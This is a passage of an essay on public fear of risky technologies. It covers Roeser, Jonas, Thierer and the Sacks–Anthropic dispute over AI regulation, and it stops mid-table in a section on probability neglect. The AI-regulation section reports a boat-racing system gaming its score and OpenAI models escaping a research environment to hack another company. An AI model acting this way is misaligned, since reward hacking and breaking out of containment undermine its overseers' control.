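Kahan's group followed up the correlation in the surveys with experiments. Together, the results are a serious problem for Sunstein's explanation, but they are much weaker support for the idea that fear is a form of perception. The two camps cannot both be right about whether the planet is warming, so the members of at least one are using considerable intelligence to defend a false belief. If the standard is accurate belief, their judgement is distorted, whether they reached it quickly or slowly. Sunstein can therefore be wrong about the psychology and still argue that officials should ignore factual errors. But his remedy looks weaker, because experts are also careful reasoners who belong to groups.

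### What death counts leave out

In December 2018, the *New York Times* reported that people in Arizona were throwing rocks at experimental self-driving cars, slashing their tyres and waving guns at them. One of Uber's cars had already hit and killed a local person. A man named O'Polka told the newspaper, "I don't want to be their real-world mistake." *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?* (Nyholm, 2020) uses the story to introduce Roeser's theory.

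O'Polka has a good case by death count only if the cars kill more people than human drivers do. But he also objected that companies were running an experiment on public roads and nobody had asked the people who lived there whether they wanted to take part, an objection that would stand even if the cars were safer.

Roeser thinks that emotions such as indignation, sympathy and fear alert people to moral problems of this kind. Roeser, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), lists several that a calculation of expected loss leaves out:

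- whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefits
- whether they accepted it or someone imposed it on them
- whether the harm would come from malice, from negligence or in spite of proper care
- whether anyone could stop the harm once it had started

The last of these is why she would not treat a nuclear meltdown and a steady toll of road deaths as equal, even if the expected losses were similar. A government can learn from road accidents and make roads safer, but it may be unable to stop a meltdown, and the damage could last for generations.

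Roeser relies partly on Slovic's studies of risk perception. Slovic and his colleagues found that laypeople's estimates of how many deaths various technologies cause each year were close to experts' estimates, but their judgments of how *risky* the technologies were differed widely from the experts'. Laypeople seemed to mean more by "risk" than the number of deaths, and Slovic's team eventually identified eighteen other considerations, including fairness and choice.

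Roeser attributes the difference to laypeople using their emotions while experts rely mostly on numbers. Slovic's figures don't establish this by themselves. A lawyer could learn from the permit for the road tests that nobody had consulted the residents, without feeling anything. Roeser answers that people need emotion to grasp why such a fact matters in a particular case, and she cites Damasio's brain-injured patients in support. She also denies that emotion is the opposite of thought. Guilt, for example, includes both a pang and the belief that one has done wrong, and without the pang it would not be guilt. If she is right, moral emotions don't fit neatly into either System 1 or System 2.

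Roeser warns policymakers against two pitfalls. In the technocratic pitfall, they disregard the public's emotions and follow the experts. In the populist pitfall, they take the emotions as given and ban the technology, or do whatever else will win public support. Technocrats and populists both assume that emotions are irrational, so neither asks people what their emotions are about. Roeser writes in her 2018 book that "emotions should be the starting point of risk debates" (quoted in Hayenhjelm 2020, *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*).

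In Arizona, a technocrat would have published the accident rate per mile, and a populist would have taken the cars off the road. An official who followed Roeser would have asked O'Polka what angered him and, on learning that it was the lack of consent, might have let each town vote on whether to host the tests. This response is more useful than the technocrat's, because no accident rate could have addressed O'Polka's complaint.

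Sunstein also rejects both extremes, and he differs from Roeser mainly over what should come first. He wants to correct the facts and then see which concerns remain. Roeser would begin with the emotion, because she doubts that experts who begin with the numbers will ever consider consent.

### A duty to be afraid

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave fear a larger role. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979, he argued that people often discover what they value only by imagining its loss. He called this the "heuristics of fear". Because the worst effects of modern technology may be far in the future, nobody fears them spontaneously. Jonas therefore thought that people had a duty to imagine these effects and let themselves be moved. This fear is very different from the kind that troubles Sunstein, because it takes deliberate effort and concerns people who have not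 been born.

Jonas also drew from it the rule that decision-makers should give the worse forecast priority over the better one when the stakes are irreversible, above all when they include the survival of humanity.

A government might have to decide whether to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons without human approval. The hopeful forecast is that a faster response will deter attacks, and the worse forecast is that the system will mistake a false alarm for an attack and start a nuclear war. Under Jonas's rule, the government should keep a human in charge, because nobody could undo the war. But a general might forecast that an enemy with such a system will destroy a country that refused to build one. Since either choice could then lead to an irreversible disaster, the government has to estimate how likely each disaster is, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Sunstein's objection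 to the strong precautionary principle applies here too. The rule is most useful when only one of the options could end in an irreversible disaster.

### Telling good emotions from bad

A segregationist who is revolted by sharing a swimming pool also feels that he has perceived something important. Anyone who relies on emotions to perceive what matters therefore needs a way to distinguish his revulsion from O'Polka's indignation.

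Roeser acknowledges in her 2012 chapter that fear and disgust are ambiguous. Disgust at cloning, brain implants or human–animal hybrids may point to a real moral concern, or it may come from a stereotype or a phobia.

One approach is to exclude certain kinds of emotion. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), Nussbaum argues that disgust is a bad basis for law because it concerns contamination, often imaginary, and because societies have often directed it at groups they wanted to keep down. Anger, by contrast, involves the claim that someone has done wrong, which other people can assess. This approach rules out the segregationist's disgust, but he may also be afraid, and Nussbaum can hardly exclude fear, since some fears are plainly justified.

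Huang thinks it is a mistake to look for a single account of emotion, because the same emotion can be a bias in one person or situation and a perception in another. He also raises a difficulty for Kahan, which is that people have more than one identity. In one study he cites, Chinese Americans more strongly preferred competition and individuality when something made their American identity more salient. If fear expresses a person's cultural identity, her fear of a reactor might depend on which identity the previous survey question brought to mind.

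Hayenhjelm made the most damaging criticism of Roeser's book in a symposium that *Science and Engineering Ethics* published in 2020. Roeser compares moral emotions to colour vision, which is fallible but usually right. Hayenhjelm replies that people can correct a mistake about colour by looking again in better light. If one person sees an act as cruel and another sees it as just, looking again may not help, because their beliefs have shaped what they see. Roeser wants people to check their emotions against reason and against other emotions, especially compassion. But Hayenhjelm cannot see how anyone could know that compassion was the right check without already having some standard of right and wrong, and Roeser rejects general principles that might supply one.

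Hayenhjelm also thinks the comparison with vision suits situations a person can take in at a glance, such as a baby left in the hot sun. Risks are rarely like this, because the harm has not happened yet, the victims may be unknown, and whoever describes the risk has already chosen which features people will react to.

Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, a reply to her critics with the same title as the book, answers that the standard is moral truth, but that nobody has infallible access to it. People need evidence to get the facts right, logic to keep their arguments consistent, and emotion to understand what matters morally. All three can fail, and none can replace the others. Her example is a racist who argues coherently from the premise that some people are worth less than others. He will not discover his mistake through logic, but he might through compassion for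 the people he despises.

This is a reasonable account of how the racist might change his mind, but it doesn't show how a neutral observer could tell that he should. The racist might say that compassion has misled his opponents instead. Roeser recommends humility and discussion with people who see things differently, and she warns that agreement can be more dangerous than disagreement because it hides shared mistakes. This is good advice for a committee, but it doesn't give the observer a way to tell whose emotions are misleading.

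She also says she has consistently called emotions important but not necessary. But Hayenhjelm quotes one of the book's numbered claims, which is that moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge. The weaker claim, that emotions are important, is easier to defend and is enough for most of what she wants from policymakers.

Nyholm would weaken Roeser's theory further by dropping the claim that people perceive moral facts through their emotions. Most philosophers reject that claim, including many who believe that moral facts exist. Nyholm argues instead that people should consult their emotions because emotions point them towards their own values, and ethical reasoning should draw on all those values. Roeser agrees that a reader can accept her practical advice on this basis, but she thinks belief in moral truth makes her case stronger.

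Roeser is right about the problem of prejudice. The segregationist's revulsion reflects his own values quite accurately, so Nyholm's argument gives him a reason to consult it. Nyholm can reply that the segregationist must also consult his other values, perhaps including some decency towards strangers, but he may have none. Roeser can at least say that the segregationist is wrong, though neither Roeser nor Nyholm can offer a test that he would have to accept.

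A more limited test may be good enough for public policy. Officials can ask what a frightened or angry person thinks is wrong, then check whether it is true. O'Polka's complaint passes easily, because anyone can check whether the companies asked for consent, and most people can see why it matters. The patient who fears his surgeon does worse, since he accepts larger risks without complaint and would have to explain why this one is different. Under this test, officials use an emotion as a reason to investigate, and any resulting rule has to rest on what they find. The test won't settle every case, because two people can agree on every fact about nuclear waste and still disagree about whether it is wrong to leave it to their descendants.

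If emotions are only leads, it is less clear why ordinary people have to supply them. Hayenhjelm points out that a single adviser with sound emotions and good reasoning could, in principle, notice everything that matters. She thinks democracy gives a better reason to include the public, since a decision cannot be legitimate unless the people it affects have a say in it. Roeser accepts that one wise person might be enough in theory, but says that in practice everyone misses something and people in different positions notice different things.

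Another contributor to the symposium asked how people could improve their emotions. Roeser would teach this as part of ordinary education, including the training of engineers, doctors and economists. She also recommends art about risky technologies, but concedes that art can mislead and manipulate its audience, so people also need settings where they can question both the artwork and their reactions to it.

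## The third position: fear is an instrument that interested parties use

Writers who take the third position would first ask who frightened people and what they gained by it, whereas Roeser would ask what the frightened people have noticed. These writers can agree with Sunstein that the public misjudges risks, but they put much of the blame on companies, campaigners and politicians who benefit from the misjudgement. The "availability entrepreneurs" that Kuran and Sunstein describe at Love Canal had a similar role.

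### The technopanic thesis

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, applied this view to the internet in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He begins with the "fear appeal", an argument structure he takes from the philosopher Douglas Walton. The speaker describes a frightening situation, says that a certain action will cause it, and concludes that nobody should take that action. A familiar example is the claim that the government should keep violent video games away from children because the games make children violent and a child who plays them will hurt someone later.

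Thierer answers that researchers still dispute whether the games cause violence, and that upbringing or mental state may explain more of a child's violence than the games do. Many children play without any ill effect. Even if the games do affect some children, parents can screen what their children play, so a ban doesn't follow.

Thierer calls such arguments logical fallacies, which is too strong. "Don't touch that wire or it will kill you" has the same structure and is good advice if the wire is live. Thierer mostly disputes factual claims about video games, and someone would have to check the facts again for each new technology.

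Thierer uses "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially to young people's use of it. Dime novels, comic books and films all provoked one. The main tool is threat inflation. Following two political scientists, Thierer defines this as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". By this definition, someone must do the disinterested analysis before they can show that a threat is inflated.

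Much of his evidence is about who gains from fear. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that Congress set up, repeatedly said that online child pornography was a $20 billion-a-year business. A *Wall Street Journal* columnist found that the center had no evidence for the figure. When parents panicked about predators on social networks, firms that sold age-verification software pressed lawmakers to require it. Google spent years urging governments to act against Microsoft, and Microsoft later urged them to act against Google.

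Thierer borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for the alliances that result. Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they sincerely believe drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because they make more money when the legal shops are closed.

Thierer concedes that the children's charity does vital work, that many campaigners are sincerely worried, and that people often spread a panic without meaning to. Where a worry is justified, he would rather educate people and let them adapt than regulate in advance. This approach is easier to defend for harms people can recover from, such as a child's upsetting evening online, than for irreversible harms.

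Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley extend the thesis to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024). They grant that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics argue calmly. They criticize warnings of human extinction and describe two motives for them. In "Panic-as-a-Business", nonprofits say AI will wipe people out and all resources should go to preventing it. The foundation Open Philanthropy put nearly half a billion dollars into this work. In "AI Panic Marketing", companies advertise the power of their products by warning about them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

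The press has its own reasons to promote fear. An editor at the *Guardian* reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also cite interviews with early signatories of the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Most of those interviewed did not expect an apocalypse and cared more about present-day problems. The headlines therefore probably exaggerated how many experts feared extinction, but people who signed because of present-day problems were not simply repeating somebody's marketing.

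Marketing also can't explain why a company would ask for regulation, since a firm that only wanted to look powerful could boast about its models without inviting the government to inspect them. David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has offered an explanation.

### Clark, Sacks and Amodei

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a former technology journalist, published the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He recalled that as a child he saw shapes in his dark bedroom, then turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was "deeply afraid".

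One of Clark's reasons was that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about a system that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The boat never finished the race but went round in circles, hitting the same high-scoring barrel and catching fire. Clark's other reason was that AI systems had begun to write parts of the tools used to build their successors, although he said no system was yet improving itself.

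Clark's request was modest. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, children's mental health and misaligned systems. But he also expected a crisis, and he remarked that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan.

On 14 October, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53, the California law it had supported, exempted them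 (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025).

At Davos in January 2026, Sacks turned from Anthropic's motives to the public mood. He called it a "self-inflicted injury" and warned of a "fit of pessimism". If the states passed 1,200 different AI laws, he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

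By June, Amodei had gone beyond disclosure and called for compulsory outside testing of the most advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones, according to California Insider. In July the dispute turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Sacks said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban on such models, but Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign an industry letter defending them (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

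The August exchange began when the investor Gavin Baker, speaking on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Amodei answered that the cause was "a crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the promised benefits.

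Amodei said that regulation's effect on competition "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Fortune (2026) reported that he supported a body like FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American stockbrokers. Sacks compared an AI agency to the DMV, the state office where Americans wait for driving licences, and predicted long queues for model approval. A few days later he called the FINRA idea a "Trojan horse", because he expected voluntary standards to become compulsory (Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026).

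On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that the technology was "gambling with our lives". CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks's response: "I think this is becoming a panic." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also told the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability law should discipline AI companies. Slowing down alone may not be a fair test of whether the companies mean what they say, because a company that does so may lose to one that doesn't. Even a sincere company therefore has a reason to ask for a rule that binds everybody.

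President Trump went further than Sacks. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In June he had signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models, California Insider reports. The two positions are compatible, since a model that will never destroy humanity may still be dangerous enough to check.

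### What would show regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or a rule serves the companies it is supposed to control, at the public's expense. In Sacks's version, as Kahn explains it, Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Anthropic's possible benefit is poor evidence for this, since almost any rule leaves some company better off. Better evidence would be who drafted the rules, who pays for them, and whether a cheaper rule would make people just as safe.

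SB 53 counts against Sacks's claim about start-ups. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. He is not a neutral source, but anyone can check the threshold in the law.

The testing regime that Amodei proposed in June gives Sacks a better case. Suppose it cost every developer a hypothetical $20 million a year. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $65 billion by August 2026, would pay 0.03 per cent of its revenue, while a rival with $600 million in revenue would pay 3.3 per cent. Open-weight developers might fare even worse. A regulator can order Anthropic to withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the regulator might block its release.

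None of this would be capture if the tests were worth the cost and no cheaper arrangement would work. But if Congress offered to pay for smaller companies' tests and Anthropic lobbied against the offer, that would be strong evidence for Sacks's view.

Kahn thinks the fear of regulatory capture is overdone. San Francisco has food safety rules that big chains can meet more easily than family businesses, and it still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited, because a kitchen inspection costs far less than testing an advanced AI model.

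Companies can also serve their interests by weakening regulation. New Humanist cites a 2025 investigation by two campaign groups, which found that industry pressure had weakened the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, lobbying by OpenAI and others helped defeat a stricter bill in 2024. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), the journalist Timothy Noah rejects Trump's view that no rules are needed, but he worries about capture and doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

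### Fear as an argument against regulation

Sacks's warning at Davos is itself a fear appeal of the kind Walton described. The argument is that losing the AI race to China would be frightening, that a mass of state laws might cause it, and that the states should therefore hold back. Thierer's questions about video games apply here too. Do the laws actually slow American companies down? Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. A single federal standard, which Amodei says he would prefer, is also an alternative to leaving AI unregulated.

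Anthropic uses the same fear for a different purpose. In his October statement, Amodei wrote that the real risk to American leadership was selling advanced chips to China. The company's head of national security testified to the Senate on *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). In February 2026, Amodei wrote of using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries" (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Limits on chip sales would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, although Amodei says the company has given up significant revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled firms. Someone who fears China could reasonably support either man's policy, and would need evidence about chips and state laws to choose between them.

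Other opponents of regulation warn of stagnation. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, calls fear "the worst possible response to AI" in The Fulcrum's *Fear of AI Makes for Bad Policy*. He then warns that a society acting out of fear "chooses scarcity", also a frightening prospect. According to Benzinga, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya has said that too many restrictions could make American investment "go off of a cliff".

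Another such fear is tyranny. Fox News often presents "woke AI" as a threat to free speech, a theme that *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) treats as a political scare in its own right. A more serious case concerns a 2024 report that proposed monitoring the computing power used to train advanced models worldwide. The investor Peter Thiel called it a blueprint for totalitarianism. He had a financial interest in saying so, since he has money in several AI companies, as New Humanist notes. But he also had a point, because the report itself had warned that such monitoring could "entrench authoritarian regimes".

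### What a speaker's interest proves

If someone profits from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. For example, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its maker issues a warning.

- **The company would warn regardless of the facts:** the warning carries no information, and the chance stays at 10 per cent.
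- **The company is twice as likely to warn if the danger is real:** the odds go from 1 in 9 against to 2 in 9, and the chance rises to about 18 per cent.

The warning would lower the chance below 10 per cent only if the company were more likely to warn about safe models than dangerous ones. Likewise, if an investor would call any model safe, his reassurance should leave the listener's estimate at 10 per cent.

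The same goes for the donors behind AI safety groups, whom Sacks and Weiss-Blatt have presented as evidence that the alarm is artificial. Adelstein, a critic of that account, told Fortune (2025) that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right, but their agreement is also only weak evidence that the risk is serious.

Some evidence suggests that AI executives' fear is sincere. Albergotti, a journalist with long experience of corporate spin, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Coxon said that AI executives sound more frightened in private than in the press, according to The Washington Times (2026). This is one reporter's impression and one former employee's word, but it counts against the crudest version of the marketing charge, that the fear is faked.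 It doesn't show that the fear is justified, and it doesn't rule out capture, because Anthropic could be both Baptist and bootlegger, believing its warnings while benefiting from the regulation they encourage.

It is more useful to test claims that don't depend on trusting anyone. The video of Clark's boat shows that a system can pursue a score and ignore the task, but not that later systems will threaten people. Clark also predicted that an increasingly self-aware system will "surely eventually" think about how it wants to be designed, but his evidence doesn't justify the word "surely".

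Sacks's reassurances deserve the same treatment. In August 2025 he wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, had to be heavily prompted, and needed people to verify their output (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*). Eleven months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. The models may still have been pursuing a goal that people gave them, so Sacks could be right about objectives. But the incident weakens his claim that models need heavy prompting.

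People's statements against their own interests deserve extra weight. While complaining of a "moral panic", Sacks described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). His description is stronger evidence than another warning from Anthropic would be, since Anthropic sells the model and Sacks was arguing against regulating it. Amodei's admission that AI companies haven't kept their promises is credible because it also goes against his interests.

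### Loathing the messenger

People who feel contempt for a speaker don't check the speaker's claims. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Even if it was, and a publicist had planned every post, AI systems would be just as dangerous or safe as before.

Amodei's October 2025 statement shows how far this can take a debate off its subject. Clark had said that advanced AI might escape human control. A week after Sacks's attack, Amodei said that Anthropic hires Republicans as well as Democrats, that it had praised Trump's AI plan, and that a conservative think tank had found its model less politically biased than most. 404 Media covered the company's promise that its AI wasn't "woke". All of this may be true, but it doesn't address whether Clark was right to be afraid.

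People who warn about AI also attack their opponents' motives and funding. Clark said that many people "desperately want to believe" AI is only a tool, and that others were spending tremendous amounts of money to persuade the public of this. Sacks attacked Clark's motives and funding in the same way a few days later.

Suspicion of critics can also lead to pressure on them. When OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofits, its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group that had not received one, said OpenAI seemed convinced that its critics were part of a conspiracy led by Elon Musk. He also said the company meant to silence them (TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

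Thierer anticipated part of this in 2013, when he wrote that companies turning regulators on one another results in "more fear and loathing about all the players". He also quoted the economist Thomas Sowell, who listed dismissing opposing arguments as "motivated by unworthy purposes" among the marks of a crusade for government control. Sowell was describing advocates of regulation, but the description fits Sacks's attack on Anthropic just as well.

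Distrust is more useful when it leads someone to check a claim. The *Wall Street Journal* columnist who doubted the children's charity's $20 billion figure had good reason to suspect the charity's motives, since its income grew with the threats it identified. He looked for the source of the figure and found that it had none.

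## Whether fear changes how people judge a risk

Sunstein, Roeser and Thierer disagree about whether public fear deserves consideration, but all assume that it affects how dangerous people think a technology is. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1970s, and other researchers have repeated several of the best-known studies, often with much larger samples. The correlation between people's feelings and their risk estimates has held up well. It is less certain that fear causes the estimates, partly because many of the studies measured general liking or disliking instead of fear.

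### What makes a hazard frightening

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues, including Slovic, surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. The respondents rated each one on nine seven-point scales, such as how voluntarily people take the risk, how soon it kills, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

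Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so Fischhoff's team reduced the nine scales to two dimensions. A hazard scores high on *dread risk* if people think it could kill many at once, expect an accident to be fatal and feel a gut-level dread of it. It scores high on *unknown risk* if it is new and involuntary, its effects take time to appear, and neither scientists nor the people at risk understand it well.

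Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online, and dropped eight who had clearly not read the instructions. Some participants judged only the benefits of each item. Others judged only the risks, and were told to consider the risk of dying. They gave the safest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion. The average risk scores were 77 for handguns, 64 for nuclear power, 50 for motor vehicles and 20 for vaccinations.

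The ranking had barely changed since 1978, and the same two dimensions accounted for it. Dread had become more influential, though, and depended more on whether people chose the risk and could control it.

Cars kill far more Americans than nuclear power does, so the participants' ranking was wrong by death count, though it is harder to say whether it was wrong by expected loss. The ratings also don't show whether people think nuclear power is dangerous because they dread it or dread it because they have read that it is dangerous.

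Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tried again with 382 people and an updated list of 24 activities, nine of which reflected newer worries such as global warming and fake news. The two dimensions appeared again when they averaged everyone's ratings, but they found only modest support for the dimensions when they analyzed each person's ratings separately.

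Average ratings can have a pattern that few individuals share. One man may dread whatever he can't control, his sister may dread whatever is new, and their neighbour may rate everything as equally dreadful. Among several hundred people, such quirks largely cancel out, and the averages reflect only the tendencies that many people share, even if only weakly. A regulator can therefore use the two dimensions to guess which technologies will alarm the public as a whole, but they are a poor guide to why a particular resident fears the plant next door.

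### One feeling, two judgements

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found a much stronger pattern in individuals. People who thought an activity was risky also thought it did little good. This is odd because risk and benefit are separate facts. The fun of roller-blading, for example, has nothing to do with the chance of colliding with a car. Across technologies, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, since a society has little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless.

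Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people use their overall feeling about a technology to judge both its risks and its benefits, which is called the affect heuristic. People who like mobile phones would therefore rate them as safer and more useful than people who dislike them would. If the heuristic is a shortcut, people should use it more when they are in a hurry.

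In the first of two experiments, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items. About half worked under time pressure, with an on-screen clock that ran out after 5.2 seconds and beeps that continued until they answered. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, where −1 means the ratings moved in perfect opposition and 0 means they were unrelated. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on the more lenient version of the test.

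The differences were larger for some single items. Among hurried students, those who thought alcohol was riskier also tended to think it had fewer benefits (a correlation of −0.71), but among the others there was almost no relationship (0.07). For nuclear power the correlations were −0.30 and −0.07, a gap small enough to be chance. The time pressure was also fairly mild. The hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per item and the others about 5.5, so neither group deliberated for long.

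The second experiment is better evidence because Finucane and her colleagues changed people's beliefs about either a technology's risks or its benefits and measured the effect on the other. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each then read short texts with a single message, for example that the technology's risks were low, and rated everything again. The low-risk text on nuclear power described its safety record and the inspectors at every plant but mentioned no benefits. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

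The heuristic is a tendency that appears in these averages, but many individual students didn't display it. The texts changed the intended rating in only half of the 657 attempts. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 per cent of the time, moved in the opposite direction 23 per cent of the time, and otherwise did not change.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people, half American and half British. The researchers published their plan before collecting the data and used a stricter analysis. The figures below are the average changes, on a scale from 1 to 10, in the rating that the text did not discuss.

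| The text told people that | Prediction | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| risk is high | judged benefit falls | −1.01 |
| risk is low | judged benefit rises | +0.74 |
| benefit is high | judged risk falls | −0.62 |
| benefit is low | judged risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The fourth failed because people who learned that a technology was less useful than they had thought believed it but did not conclude that it was more dangerous. The original experiment offers weak evidence of the same exception, because its only two results that contradicted the predictions, for nuclear power and food preservatives, also came from the low-benefit texts.

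Efendic and colleagues offer two explanations. The low-benefit texts may have been too dull to change anyone's feelings. Readers of the one on nuclear power, for example, learned that wind turbines and energy conservation could replace it, which was unlikely to upset them. Alternatively, people may know, at least vaguely, that societies rarely tolerate things that are both useless and dangerous. A reader who hears that a food preservative does little good may reason that it must be fairly safe, and this would offset any bad feeling. If the second explanation is right, people did some sensible reasoning about risk and benefit alongside the shortcut.

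The replication does not prove that feeling plays a role, as its authors acknowledge. Neither team measured what participants felt about nuclear power after reading the texts. "Risky" and "beneficial" may simply be other words for bad and good, in which case people who hear something good about a technology will rate it more favorably on every scale, even if no emotion is involved. The American half of the sample did report their mood, and the link between risk and benefit was slightly stronger in people in a pleasant mood. But very few were in an unpleasant mood, so the result is weak evidence about frightened people.

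Whatever the mechanism, a company that publishes honest figures about the safety of its reactors will probably also persuade people that the country needs reactors, even though the figures are no evidence of this. Similarly, campaigners who publicise a real danger of a technology will probably also persuade people that it is less useful.

### A small chance and a near certainty

The affect heuristic concerns how risky people think something is. Probability neglect concerns what they do once somebody has told them the odds. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein relies heavily on an experiment that the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked people to imagine facing some chance of either losing $20 or getting a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. The median answers were these:

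| | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As each outcome became almost certain, the median amount people would pay to avoid the loss rose eighteenfold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half.

- **Town 1 (each resident has a 1% chance of a shock):** 10,000 × $7 = $70,000 to prevent about 100 shocks, or $700 per shock.
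- **Town 2 (each resident has a 99% chance of a shock):** 10,000 × $10 = $100,000 to prevent about 9,900 shocks, or roughly $10 per shock.

If a government set its budget by what people said they would pay, it would spend seventy times as much on each shock in the first town. Judged by expected loss, this is a large distortion.

That conclusion is open to at least two objections. One is that shocks and dollars differ in more than how frightening they are. Anybody can work out 1 per cent of $20, but people have no price in mind for a shock, so they may give a vague figure for reasons unrelated to emotion. A fairer test would compare the shock with something equally hard to price but much less upsetting.

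The other is that people may be paying for peace of mind. Suppose that waiting for a possible shock is unpleasant in itself, and equally unpleasant at any odds. Then each payment covers a fixed amount for the worry, *w*, plus the probability times the badness of the shock, *s*:

- 7 = *w* + 0.01*s*
- 10 = *w* + 0.99*s*

Solving these gives about $7 for the worry and $3 for the shock. This is not absurd, since many people find waiting for an injection worse than the needle. If these values are right, nobody neglected the probability. Sunstein would find it hard to dismiss this reading, because he counts fear as a real harm when he discusses arsenic in drinking water. But a person who worries exactly as much about a 1 per cent chance as about a near certainty is arguably neglecting probability in her worrying, even if her payments are consistent with how much she worries.

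Sunstein ran a study of his own on arsenic. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from their water. Some faced a risk of one in a million and others a risk of one in 100,000. Within each group, some read a plain description and others read how gruesome and painful the cancer would be. Their average answers were roughly as follows:

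| | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
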